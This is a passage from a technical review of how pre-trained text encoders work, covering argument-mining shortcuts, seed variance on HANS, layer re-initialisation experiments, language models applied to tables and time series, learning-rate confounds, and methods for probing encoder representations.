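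The scores also have little room to fall, because their average of 0.57 is only 0.07 above guessing. An encoder that used no function words would therefore score about the same as one that used them to little effect.

The home scores have more room to fall, and removing the function words does lower them somewhat. Excluding AEC, the best home score averages 0.79 on full sentences and 0.74 on content words, so content words alone give more than four-fifths of the advantage over guessing. AEC's scores collapsed without its markers, which shows that the test can detect a reliance on function words.

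Content words such as "better", "harmful" and "evidence" may well be more common in arguments on any subject, so content words are not necessarily topic words. In the last column of the table, encoders that learned from the content words of 16 datasets scored 0.61 to 0.62 on a seventeenth, well above guessing, although the datasets share few topics. Some of what they learned from content words evidently transfers. It depends on which words occur, so it isn't a contextual cue, but it isn't a shortcut either. The experiment makes a good case that single words account for most of what these classifiers achieve, but the claim that the words are quirks of one dataset rests on the transfer matrix.

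### Runs that differ only in their random start

An experiment on MNLI, the sentence-pair task, shows that the same encoder and dataset can lead to different kinds of classifier. The argument-mining results, which describe averages over datasets, might suggest otherwise.

The shortcut here is word overlap. If every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the right answer is often "it follows". HANS, a test set built to expose this shortcut, includes pairs where it fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", even though both sentences use the same words. Telling them apart requires knowing who visited whom, which is a contextual cue in the strict sense.

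In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs used the same pre-trained weights and labelled examples, and differed only in the head's random starting values and the order of the examples. On ordinary MNLI sentences, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On the HANS pairs with subject and object swapped, the scores ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

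A run that scored 0% gave the answer that word overlap suggests for every swapped pair, while one that scored 66% rejected that answer for two pairs out of three. Because "doesn't follow" is correct for all of these pairs, the better run could have scored higher just by giving that answer more often, without working out who visited whom. But *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts the experiment and describes the more successful runs as using syntactic features and the others as treating a sentence much like an unordered bag of words.

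Juneja and colleagues later found that, of the 100 runs, those that did well on HANS and those that failed ended up in different basins, which are regions of weight settings with low training error and higher error between them. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* also reports this finding. McCoy and colleagues had suggested something similar, that fine-tuning can settle on many solutions that fit the training data equally well.

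This variation between runs counts against a strict version of the second view, because MNLI permits the shortcut but doesn't make every run rely on it to the same degree. The variation is also a problem for the first view. All the runs started from the same backbone, with whatever grammar BERT learned in pre-training, yet some didn't use that grammar on these pairs. Training on MNLI does little to encourage its use, since word order hardly matters there.

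Ordinary test scores don't help identify the better runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT-base and BERT-large on MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task. BERT-base's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but most of this variation came from the particular sentences in the test set. The estimated standard deviation on unlimited data from the same source was only 0.21 points. For BERT-large the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality. Runs of the smaller model can thus be almost equally good on familiar data, yet McCoy and colleagues' results show that such runs can differ widely on unfamiliar data.

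### Names and their contexts

Relying on single words is often reasonable when finding the names of people, places and organisations. "Paris", for example, is usually a place in any dataset. But a new or ambiguous name requires context. In "X abdicated the throne", the words around X show that it must be a person.

*Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions* (2020) examines whether name recognisers use the name itself or its context. Context had some influence on their predictions, but their performance came mainly from recognising certain words as names of a particular type. The researchers also asked people to infer the type from the context alone. People sometimes succeeded where the system had made an error, so those sentences contained a contextual cue that the system had missed. In other sentences, the context doesn't determine the type,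 so a system has little except the name to rely on.

Knowing many names is part of the task, so this is a less serious failing than relying on "plastic" to find arguments. But it affects evaluation in a similar way, because a system that uses context poorly can still score high on a test set full of familiar names.

### Whether better training helps

Defenders of encoders can reply that these failures reflect how researchers train the encoders, and that training aimed at the task itself would help. Feger and colleagues offer evidence for this from WRAP and from training on several datasets at once.

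WRAP started as BERTweet, an encoder pre-trained on tweets. Further contrastive training moved the vectors of tweets in the same category closer together and those of tweets in different categories further apart. The categories came from TACO, which sorts tweets by whether they contain an inference, information, both or neither. BERTweet's vectors mostly didn't separate these categories. Feger reports that only 27% of the tweets with an inference but no information had vectors that matched their category, compared with 64% in WRAP. When he froze BERTweet and trained a classifier on its vectors, the F1 for this category was zero. This is evidence against the idea that general pre-training already provides the cues for arguments in a form that a classifier can easily use.

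After full fine-tuning on TACO, the difference between BERTweet and WRAP was much smaller. BERTweet reached a macro F1 of 0.85 at separating arguments from other tweets, and WRAP reached 0.87.

WRAP had the best score in 133 of the 289 cells of the transfer matrix (46%). Its extra training was designed around TACO's categories, so TACO is not a fair test of how well it handles unfamiliar data. Without the cells that involve TACO, WRAP still had the best score in 108 of 256 (42%), whereas four equally good encoders would each be best in about 25%. Leaving out the tests on TACO lowers WRAP's average over the matrix from 0.61 to about 0.60. Its lead is therefore small, but it extends beyond the group's own dataset.

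WRAP's lead over RoBERTa is smaller with 16 training datasets. WRAP averages 0.664 and RoBERTa 0.651, or 0.658 and 0.651 without TACO. A gap of 0.007 is too small to mean much with 340 test sentences per dataset.

The word-removal test gives WRAP better support. Without the function words, WRAP loses its advantage over BERT, and both score 0.56. Even if WRAP had fallen to guessing on every TACO test, that would explain only about 0.015 of the 0.05 drop, so WRAP seems to have gained something from the removed words that helped on other datasets too. It is less certain whether the contrastive training was responsible, because the comparison doesn't include plain BERTweet, and pre-training on tweets may have contributed.

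Training on 16 datasets raised the averages to between 0.63 and 0.66, and removing the function words then lowered the scores of BERT and RoBERTa by 0.03, more than before. Feger and colleagues take this as a sign that mixed data reduces reliance on shortcuts. But the mixed training set was 16 times as large, with about 16,300 sentences instead of 1,020, and they had no mixed set of the original size for comparison, so more data alone might have produced some of the gain.

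Training on all 16 other datasets together never beat training on the best single one. Its best score was lower for 16 of the 17 test datasets and equal for the remaining one. On ARGUMINSCI, training on ABSTRCT alone gave 0.77, while training on all 16 others gave 0.59. In practice, nobody can choose the best source after seeing the results, so mixed data may still be the safer option. But the results suggest that a dataset with compatible labels can help more than variety, and that conflicting definitions do harm in training as well as in testing.

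The 2026 Touché results point to a different remedy, avoiding fine-tuning. The fine-tuned RoBERTa averaged 0.80 on the ten known datasets and 0.65 on the newly labelled tweets. The winning entry used GPT-5.2, a decoder, and scored 0.73 on the known datasets and 0.80 on the tweets. The conference programme of Touché (2026) lists it as in-context learning, where a model gets examples in its prompt and its weights stay fixed. Since GPT-5.2 did better on the tweets, they can't have been inherently harder, and RoBERTa's drop probably reflects what it learned from the ten datasets. But GPT-5.2 is also far larger and had far more pre-training, and the original TACO tweets had been public since 2024, so the comparison doesn't show that an encoder would do as well without fine-tuning.

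## The view that the pre-trained weights contribute less than they seem to

A network can learn a good deal from labelled examples without pre-training. On MNLI, a RoBERTa that Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned from random weights beat guessing by about 60% as much as the normally pre-trained model did. On this view, people often credit pre-training with gains that came from the architecture, the processing of the input or the labelled data.

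To test this, researchers remove the backbone or replace its weights with random ones, keep everything else, and train again. If the score hardly changes, the pre-trained weights were not needed for it. Most of these experiments use decoders, and many involve tables, images or measurements instead of ordinary text, so they are only indirect evidence about BERT-like encoders. The main exception is a study of BERT itself.

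### Re-initialising part of BERT

Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, kept the first k of BERT-base's 12 layers and randomised the rest, a method known as partial re-initialisation. Layer i starts fine-tuning with

θᵢ = the pre-trained weights if i ≤ k, random weights if i > k

They drew the random weights from the distribution that BERT's developers used before pre-training, kept the pre-trained word embeddings, and then fine-tuned the whole model. Setting k to 12 gives ordinary BERT, and when k is 0, only the embeddings are pre-trained.

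Unlike cutting layers off, randomizing them keeps the network the same size, so a lower score can't be due to a smaller network. BERT also adds each layer's input to its output, which lets the model learn to ignore a randomized layer that doesn't help.

They used three tasks: judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive (SST-2), whether a passage answers a question (QNLI), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). They fine-tuned on 500, 5,000 or 50,000 examples, but CoLA has only 8,500. Because a sample of 500 can be unrepresentative, they ran those experiments 50 times with different samples.

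The value of a pre-trained layer depended heavily on the amount of labelled data. With large samples, most of the gain came from the early layers. With small samples, keeping only the early layers could bring almost no benefit. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the network can learn a substitute for the middle and later layers from a large dataset, but depends on their pre-trained weights when the dataset is small. This supports the third view for BERT's upper layers when labels are plentiful, but not for its lower layers.

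Tamkin and colleagues also trained a probe for each task on every layer of the frozen model. On all three tasks, the probes did little better than chance on the first six layers. Yet keeping those six layers and randomising the other six raised accuracy considerably after fine-tuning on the larger samples. They conclude that the layers where probes do well are neither necessary nor sufficient for high accuracy. A layer can evidently be a good starting point for learning a feature that probes cannot yet detect in its output. With 500 examples, the fine-tuning results followed the probing results more closely, perhaps because fine-tuning on so little data changes the network less before it overfits.

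Randomising blocks of three layers showed that the important layers differed by task. QNLI depended almost entirely on the first four layers, SST-2 suffered most from losing the middle ones, and the effect on CoLA was more even. Randomising a single layer had little effect, except for the first layer on CoLA. Testing layers one at a time might therefore suggest that hardly any of them matter, even though randomising all of them greatly reduces performance.

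Pre-trained weights might also help simply because their scale suits further training, whatever they encode. To check this, Tamkin and colleagues shuffled BERT's 12 pre-trained layers into ten random orders and fine-tuned each version. Every layer kept its weights, and so their scale, but average performance fell to only a little above that of a randomly initialised network. BERT's advantage on these tasks must therefore come largely from how the layers work together.

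### Tables and text

Fadlon and Bar (2026), in *How Much Pretraining Does Structured Data Need?*, applied the same method to two small decoders, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1B. They compared five datasets of tables, on heart disease, incomes, bank customers, credit risk and house prices, with three of ordinary text. They turned each table row into text, such as "Age: 58, Sex: M, Chest Pain Type: ATA", and added a question, in this case whether the patient has heart disease. The text tasks were SST-2, TREC (sorting questions by type) and SNLI, which resembles MNLI.

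They kept the pre-trained embeddings, gave the random weights the same spread as the pre-trained ones, and usually ran each experiment three times. With all the training data, the models with random weights did about as well as the pre-trained ones on tabular data, and sometimes better. On the text tasks, the pre-trained models stayed well ahead, even on SNLI, which has 549,000 training pairs.

One likely reason is that a table row needs little interpretation. Each value comes right after its name, and the names appear in the same order in every row. In ordinary text, the words that matter can be related in many different ways.

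The benefit of pre-training also depended on the amount of training data. On tables, pre-training helped most with about 128 to 512 examples. With 32 examples both versions did badly, and from about 1,024 the gap between them became small. On text the gap was large at every size, although it shrank sharply with the full training set.

Fadlon and Bar then varied how many pre-trained layers they kept. On tables, the benefit levelled off after the first layer or two. On text, accuracy mostly rose with more layers, though it levelled off earlier for TREC. A model cut down to one transformer layer also did about as well on the tables as the full model.

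From this, they conclude that nearly all the transferable information for tables is in the lowest layers. This conclusion seems too strong, because with enough data a model with no pre-trained layers did nearly as well. The pre-trained embeddings may be more important, since they already carry some of the meaning of words like "pain" and "age". Every version had them, so even the random models benefited from some pre-training.

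The comparison slightly favoured pre-training, because Fadlon and Bar reported the better of full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation for the pre-trained models but used only full fine-tuning for the random ones. This makes the small gaps on tables more convincing, but the gaps on text may be somewhat too large. The house-price task adds little evidence because the fine-tuned Llama scored perfectly on it, which suggests that the task is too easy to separate good models. On SNLI, Fadlon and Bar excluded runs with many malformed answers. Some of the Gemma results therefore come from a single run, and the exclusions may make the re-initialised models look better than they are.

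### Forecasting without the language model

Time-series forecasting is further from language than tables are. It means predicting future values of a measurement, such as electricity use, from its past values. Several recent systems convert these past values into vectors, pass them through a pre-trained language model, and turn the output into a forecast with a final layer. Their developers hoped that a model trained on sequences of words would also work well on sequences of numbers.

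Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested three such systems. Time-LLM uses LLaMA, a decoder with nearly seven billion parameters, and CALF and OneFitsAll use GPT-2, a much smaller decoder. For each system, they built three reduced versions, or ablations. The first removed the language model and passed the input vectors straight to the final layer. The second replaced the language model with a single attention layer, and the third with a single transformer block, both with random starting weights. They trained each ablation and compared its errors with the original's on 13 datasets, using two error measures, for a total of 26 comparisons per system.

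Time-LLM did worse than at least one of its ablations in all 26 comparisons, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19. The ablations also trained much faster. On a weather dataset, Time-LLM took 3,003 minutes to train, while its ablations took about two.

The counts make the language models look worse than they were, because three ablations competed against one original. If all four versions were equally good, an ablation would come first in about 19.5 of 26 comparisons by chance, which is almost exactly the OneFitsAll result. A fairer comparison sets the original against only the version with no language model. The last two columns of the table give those results, counted from the errors that Tan and colleagues report, and the remaining cases are ties at the reported precision.

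| System | Best of three ablations beats original | Version without language model beats original | Original beats version without language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 26 | 16 | 9 |
| CALF | 22 | 18 | 7 |
| OneFitsAll | 19 | 13 | 11 |

The systems without a language model still won more often, 47 times against 27. This is good evidence that the language model did not reliably help, but weaker evidence that it did harm. The Time-LLM result also depends on Tan and colleagues' own rerun. The errors originally published for Time-LLM were lower on most of its eight datasets, and they beat all three ablations in 9 of 16 comparisons. Whatever raised the errors in the rerun may have affected the ablations too, so the published figures aren't a fair comparison either.

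Tan and colleagues also replaced the weights of CALF's language model with random ones, which tests the effect of pre-training without changing the architecture. Pre-training helped a little when they froze the language model. The pre-trained version had the lower error in 14 of 16 comparisons, though by about 3% at most. When they trained the language model, pre-training made no consistent difference, and the pre-trained version had the lower error in only 7 of 16 comparisons. The trained versions weren't perfectly matched, since the pre-trained one used low-rank adaptation and the random one trained all its weights.

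If the language models had a special ability to handle sequences, shuffling the past values should raise their error more than it raises the ablations' error. On a dataset of electricity transformer readings, shuffling raised Time-LLM's error by 52% and its ablations' by 50 to 56%. On a flu dataset, it raised Time-LLM's error by 99% and the ablations' by 73 to 77%. Tan and colleagues conclude that the language models have no such ability, but the flu result doesn't fit that conclusion.

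Having less data didn't clearly favour the language models either. With a tenth of the training data, Time-LLM and the version without a language model were about even, while CALF did worse than its ablations in 12 of 14 comparisons. This differs from what Fadlon and Bar found for tables, but a tenth of these datasets can still contain a thousand or more time steps per series, far more than 128 rows of a table.

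### Retrained parts can hide what the backbone does

When researchers remove a part and retrain the rest, the remaining parts can learn to do what the missing part did. The new score therefore measures how well a system can do the task without the backbone, not how much the backbone contributed to the original system. The distinction hardly matters to someone choosing a forecasting system, since the one without the backbone is as accurate and takes less compute. It does matter for claims about what pre-trained weights contain. The same objection applies to experiments that remove an added module from a text classifier.

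Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokenizer Bias to Backbone Capability*, found evidence that pre-trained weights contribute less than they seem to in forecasting. They built three versions of a 12-layer GPT-2: one with the usual weights from pre-training on text, one with weights that passed the input through almost unchanged, and one they had pre-trained on a large collection of time series. They froze all three and trained small input and output networks around them on several public datasets. The three versions performed about equally well.

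The model pre-trained on time series should have had an advantage, but it didn't show one. This kind of test therefore probably can't detect a useful backbone on small datasets, and equal scores for a language model and its ablation are weaker evidence than Tan and colleagues suppose. Alternatively, pre-training on time series may bring little benefit for these datasets.

The input and output networks adapted to their training data. When Zhang and colleagues trained them on electricity use and tested them on the transformer readings, the squared error was 0.368, close to the 0.362 of networks trained on the transformer readings. Networks trained on exchange rates had an error of 1.079 on the same test, with the same frozen backbone.

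To reduce this effect, Zhang and colleagues trained the input and output networks on a much larger collection and tested the system on datasets it had not seen. The language model showed some promise, but did not consistently beat models trained on large amounts of time-series data. Their results therefore cast more doubt on the 2024 study's method than on its conclusion.

A larger study made in reply is more favourable to pre-training. In *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained forecasting systems on 55 datasets together and tested transfer on seven others. Together, these datasets contain over eight billion observations. They compared systems that used a pre-trained GPT-2, a GPT-2 with random weights, or no language model.

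With the language model frozen, the pre-trained GPT-2 beat the random one on all 17 datasets tested, ten familiar and seven new. But the frozen random GPT-2 also did worse than no language model on all 17. It seems to have garbled the input in a way the trained parts couldn't repair, so beating it is weak evidence that pre-training helps. The frozen pre-trained GPT-2 did better than no language model on six of the ten familiar datasets and six of the seven new ones.

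When they fine-tuned the language model, the pre-trained version beat both a trainable, randomly initialized GPT-2 and a system with no language model on seven of the ten familiar datasets and five of the seven new ones. The random GPT-2 also beat the system with no language model on 14 of the 17, so the architecture contributed too. Qiu and colleagues conclude that pre-training matters most when the test data differs from the training data. The results from their frozen system fit this, but the fine-tuned version beat the alternatives about equally often on familiar and new datasets, and there were only seven new ones.

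Other recent work hasn't settled the matter. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2026), a study of chaotic systems such as the double pendulum, found that a forecaster with pre-trained GPT-2 layers generally beat one with a randomly initialised transformer of the same depth and width, though the study used only two layers of each. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) judge in their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that current evidence doesn't establish that language models extrapolate numbers more accurately than specialised models.

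### The learning rate as a confound

Training settings, especially the learning rate, can also distort a comparison between pre-trained and random weights. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, and a rate that suits a small set of trainable parameters can ruin a network in which every weight is trained.

Researchers have disputed whether pre-training on text helps with tasks outside language. In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze nearly all of GPT-2 and trained only the input and output layers, the vectors that mark positions, and some scaling parameters. Together these made up less than 0.1% of the network. On seven tasks, including recalling strings of bits, recognising images and classifying proteins, they found that the frozen model did about as well as transformers trained in full. If text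 had taught GPT-2 such general skills, it would be hard to argue that the pre-trained weights contribute less than they seem to.

Pre-training did help the frozen network. On handwritten digits (MNIST), the pre-trained version scored 98.0% and a version with random weights scored 91.7%. But when Lu and colleagues gave the random weights the same average and spread as the pre-trained ones, layer by layer, the score rose to 97.2%, so most of the benefit on this task came from the scale of the weights. The same change lowered the score on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, so scale doesn't explain the benefit in general.

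Lu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 for all but one task. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the tasks with rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. They used separate validation data to pick the best rate for each version of the network, and averaged the results over three runs. The table gives the test accuracy. In ListOps, the network must compute the result of nested operations on lists of digits. In the task in the last column, it receives each photograph one pixel at a time.

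| Version of GPT-2 | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Frozen, pre-trained | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Fully trained, random | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Fully trained, pre-trained | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

With tuned rates, full training beat freezing on every task. The original rate of 0.001 was just below the point where full training broke down, so it had made the frozen network look better by comparison. On the pixel task, any lower rate would have reversed the ranking. On ListOps, every rate they tried between 0.00001 and 0.001 gave a different order of the four versions. (The ListOps scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because Rothermel and colleagues also fixed errors in the data processing that had cut off long inputs and dropped closing brackets.)

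The benefit of pre-training depended on whether the network was frozen. On CIFAR-10, pre-training added 4.5 points to the frozen network and nothing to the fully trained one. On the pixel task, it added 10.5 points with freezing and 5.8 without. Experiments with frozen backbones can therefore make pre-training look more valuable than it is for ordinary fine-tuning. Lu, Grover and colleagues' 2022 conference paper, *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, nevertheless repeated the claim that freezing does about as well as full training. It based each accuracy on a single run and used the same default learning rate.

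Re-initialisation experiments have the same weakness. A learning rate that works for fine-tuning pre-trained weights may be a poor choice for random ones, so the comparison may underestimate what the architecture can learn from the labels. Tamkin and colleagues tried a rate five times higher for BERT's random layers, which made the results more variable but no better. Fadlon and Bar used a rate of 0.0002 throughout. A better rate might have brought their random models closer to the pre-trained ones on text, although tuning is unlikely to have closed such large gaps.

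*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) used a single frozen layer of Gemma 4 31B, a much larger decoder, in a system for a robot manipulation task. With the pre-trained layer, the system succeeded 60% of the time on average over three runs, compared with about 1% with a random layer. The three runs had a standard deviation of 46 points, and one ended at 0%. Another pre-trained layer gave a steadier 42%, so the advantage over random weights is probably real. But a frozen random layer is a weak baseline, as the forecasting results showed, and an existing method without Gemma reached 74%.

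### When the view holds

The third view is most convincing when labelled data is plentiful and the task requires little understanding of language. Predictions from tables with a thousand or more rows fit this description. Forecasting partly fits it, though pre-training may help when the data comes from a new source.

This view is least convincing for text with few labels. In the argument-mining comparison by Feger and colleagues, the encoders had only 1,020 training sentences per dataset. The gaps that Fadlon and Bar found on text with similar amounts of training data suggest that an encoder with random layers would do considerably worse. More labels narrow the gap, but may not close it if the task depends on how words relate. On PAWS, Sinha and colleagues' RoBERTa without pre-training still scored 38 points below the normal one.

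Even on text, a large loss from re-initialisation doesn't show that the pre-trained layers supplied contextual cues, because randomising a layer also removes any knowledge of which words tend to occur together. Tamkin and colleagues, and Fadlon and Bar, kept the word embeddings, so the layers above must have contributed something beyond the meanings of single words. But that could still be knowledge of word co-occurrence, which RoBERTa also learned from shuffled sentences.

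## Does a probe read the encoder or learn the task itself?

Much of the evidence that encoders contain contextual information comes from probes, but a probe is also a trained part that researchers add to the encoder. If a probe labels "dog" as a noun, the vector may represent the part of speech, or it may represent only the word "dog" and the probe may have learned from its own training examples that "dog" is a noun. The accuracy is the same in both cases. This is a problem in practice too, since Sinha and colleagues' dependency probe scored about 80 on a model whose pre-training text contained no real sentences.

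### Random labels for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested probes on labels that a probe can only memorise. They call this a control task. For parts of speech, it has four steps:

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. If "dog" draws the adverb tag, the correct answer for "dog" is always "adverb".
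3. Train the same kind of probe on the same vectors to predict these tags.
4. Subtract the result from the accuracy on the real tags:

selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on control tags

Grammar doesn't help predict the control tags, so the probe has to identify each word from its vector and memorise its tag. It can only guess the tags of words missing from the training data.

Hewitt and Liang probed the first contextual layer of the recurrent network ELMo.

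| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a large hidden layer to the linear probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 on the random ones. The large probe could therefore have reached much of its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags by memorising words. Shrinking the hidden layer barely lowered that accuracy, so most of the layer's capacity was unnecessary. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes, randomly switches off units during training, but it didn't reliably help.

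Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the answers, but it may not have done so on the real task, where using information in the vectors may be easier than memorising.

Selectivity also depends on how hard the control task is. In another experiment, the probe had to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on. For the control, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 on the real task and 93.0 on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. Remembering one of three rules per word is easier than finding the right word in a long sentence, so this result doesn't mean that ELMo's vectors contain no grammar. A selectivity of 5 on one task therefore can't be compared with a selectivity of 25 on another.

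Belinkov also points out that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is unclear how to apply them to whole sentences. A probe can memorise a random label for each word because words recur, but most sentences occur only once, so memorising their labels would not help on the test set. A probe for arguments would need a different control.

### Untrained encoders as a baseline

Another approach is to keep the task and change the encoder. The researcher trains the same probe on a network with random weights and computes

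gain from training = accuracy on the trained encoder − accuracy on the untrained encoder

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared trained and untrained recurrent networks and found a surprisingly small gain from training. The untrained network was only 3 points behind the best trained one on part-of-speech tags. It was 8 points behind on a set of 1,327 finer tags, which describe how each word combines with its neighbours.

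The result changed when the probe was trained on 1% of the labelled sentences. The best trained network lost 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on the finer tags. The untrained network fell below all the trained ones and below a simple rule that gives each word its most frequent tag.

Zhang and Bowman suggest that an untrained network still mixes neighbouring words into each vector, so a probe with enough examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to name a neighbouring word from a single vector, and probes on the untrained network did better than those on any trained one. The untrained network's vectors preserved more about which words were nearby, but a probe needed far more examples to predict the tags from them.

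Hewitt and Liang combined the two controls. They ran an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's trained word vectors and used linear probes to compare it with ELMo's own two contextual layers.

| Vectors | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate than one on an untrained layer, but its selectivity is 11 points higher. This is because individual words are harder to identify from the second layer's vectors, so the probe has to predict the tags in another way.

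The middle column also shows that control tasks don't measure only what the probe learns by itself. If they did, the same linear probe should score about the same on all three sets of vectors, but its scores differ by ten points.

*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) makes this objection explicit, using GPT-2, a decoder. A probe with a hidden layer scored 69.6% on control tags with the pre-trained GPT-2 and 45.7% with a randomised one, so control accuracy depends on the vectors as well as the probe.

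They also tried a method without a separate probe, in which they trained a short sequence of vectors to place before the input and had GPT-2 produce the tag as its next token. One control tested the methods on a GPT-2 with random weights, where a lower score is better. The new method did best of the three, scoring 13.1%, hardly more than the 12.6% for always choosing the most common tag, while the two ordinary probes scored 38.8% and 47.9%. But it did worst on the other control, with a selectivity of 19.8, compared with 40.8 for the linear probe and 24.4 for the probe with a hidden layer.

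I don't think the random-network result is decisive. The method works through GPT-2's own layers, so randomising them removes what GPT-2 learned but may also disable the method.

The comparison also depends on which weights are random. The untrained layer on top of ELMo made control tags easier to learn, whereas randomising GPT-2 made them harder. This is probably because Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors, while Li and colleagues randomised everything. A gain "over a random encoder" therefore includes the contribution of the word vectors only if the random encoder's word vectors were randomised too.

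### Counting effort as well as accuracy

Zhang and Bowman's gap appeared only when the probe had few examples, so the result depended on how much data they gave it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that covers many training sizes at once.

Suppose that two people both have the encoder's vectors, but only one of them has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If a shared probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.015 bits when p is 0.99. The online code works as follows:

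1. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without a probe. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
2. Both people train the same probe, from the same random start, on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses this probe to encode the next, larger block.
4. They repeat the last two steps until all the labels have arrived.

The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(y from tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | x from tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁)

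where x stands for the vectors and y for the labels, tᵢ is the number of labels sent after i blocks, and θᵢ is the probe trained on those labels. The sum runs over every block after the first. In the experiments, the first block contained 0.1% of the data, and the amount sent roughly doubled with each step.

A probe that needs many examples predicts the early blocks badly, which adds bits to the total. Two probes can therefore reach the same final accuracy with very different code lengths. The probe that learned faster has the shorter code, which suggests that its input vectors encode the property in a simpler form.

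On ELMo's embedding layer, the probe scored 93.7% on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on control tags, which are assigned to words at random. It could do better on the control tags because this layer gives a word the same vector in every sentence. That is enough to identify the word's single control tag, but not to tell whether "run" is a noun or a verb. The code was still shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the control tags, because memorising a random tag for every word takes many examples. Voita and Titov repeated this with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of them, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten.

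They also compared trained ELMo with a version whose layers above the embeddings were random. The table gives results for the first contextual layer, with code lengths in kilobits.

| Property | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random | Code, embedding layer | Code, trained | Code, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 462 | 192 | 294 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4 | 77.6 | 1,149 | 570 | 1,081 |
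| Dependency label | 94.0 | 90.3 | 175 | 74 | 106 |
| Semantic role | 91.9 | 84.4 | 381 | 212 | 365 |
| Coreference | 92.9 | 90.7 | 60 | 51 | 65 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the trained and random networks differ by only 2 points in accuracy, but the random network's code is 53% longer. Code length therefore separates trained from random networks much more clearly than accuracy does.

It is less reliable as a measure of *how much* training contributed. Voita and Titov conclude that random layers gain at most half as much from context as trained ones. This roughly holds for compression ratios, but in bits the random network saves about two-thirds as much as the trained one on dependency labels (69 kilobits versus 101).

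The size of the gap between the random and trained networks depends partly on the code. Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights along with the labels. On phrase types, the random network's saving is 12% of the trained network's under the online code and 53% under the variational code. Both codes rank the networks the same way, so the ranking is a safer conclusion than the size of the gap.

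### An encoder cannot add information to a sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, questioned whether probing for information makes sense at all. They define the information that a vector R gives about a property T as

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about T in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left once R is available. Their argument then has three steps:

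1. An encoder computes its vectors from the sentence S and nothing else. Processing can't create information about T, so I(T; BERT(S)) ≤ I(T; S).
2. BERT almost certainly gives different vectors to different sentences. In principle, then, one could recover the sentence from its vectors, and no information is lost.
3. Therefore I(T; BERT(S)) = I(T; S). The vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

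The same reasoning applies to an untrained network if it also keeps sentences distinct. Asking whether BERT "contains" information about subjects and objects is then uninteresting, because the input sentence already contained that information.

Pimentel and colleagues also disagree with Hewitt and Liang about which probe to use. They favour the most accurate probe, however complex, because a probe can only underestimate the information in the vectors and the most accurate one therefore gives the best estimate. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. They object that control tasks are unlike language, because each word has only one label and a lookup table is therefore the best possible solution.

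In place of a control task, they use a control function c, which removes something from the vectors, and measure

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

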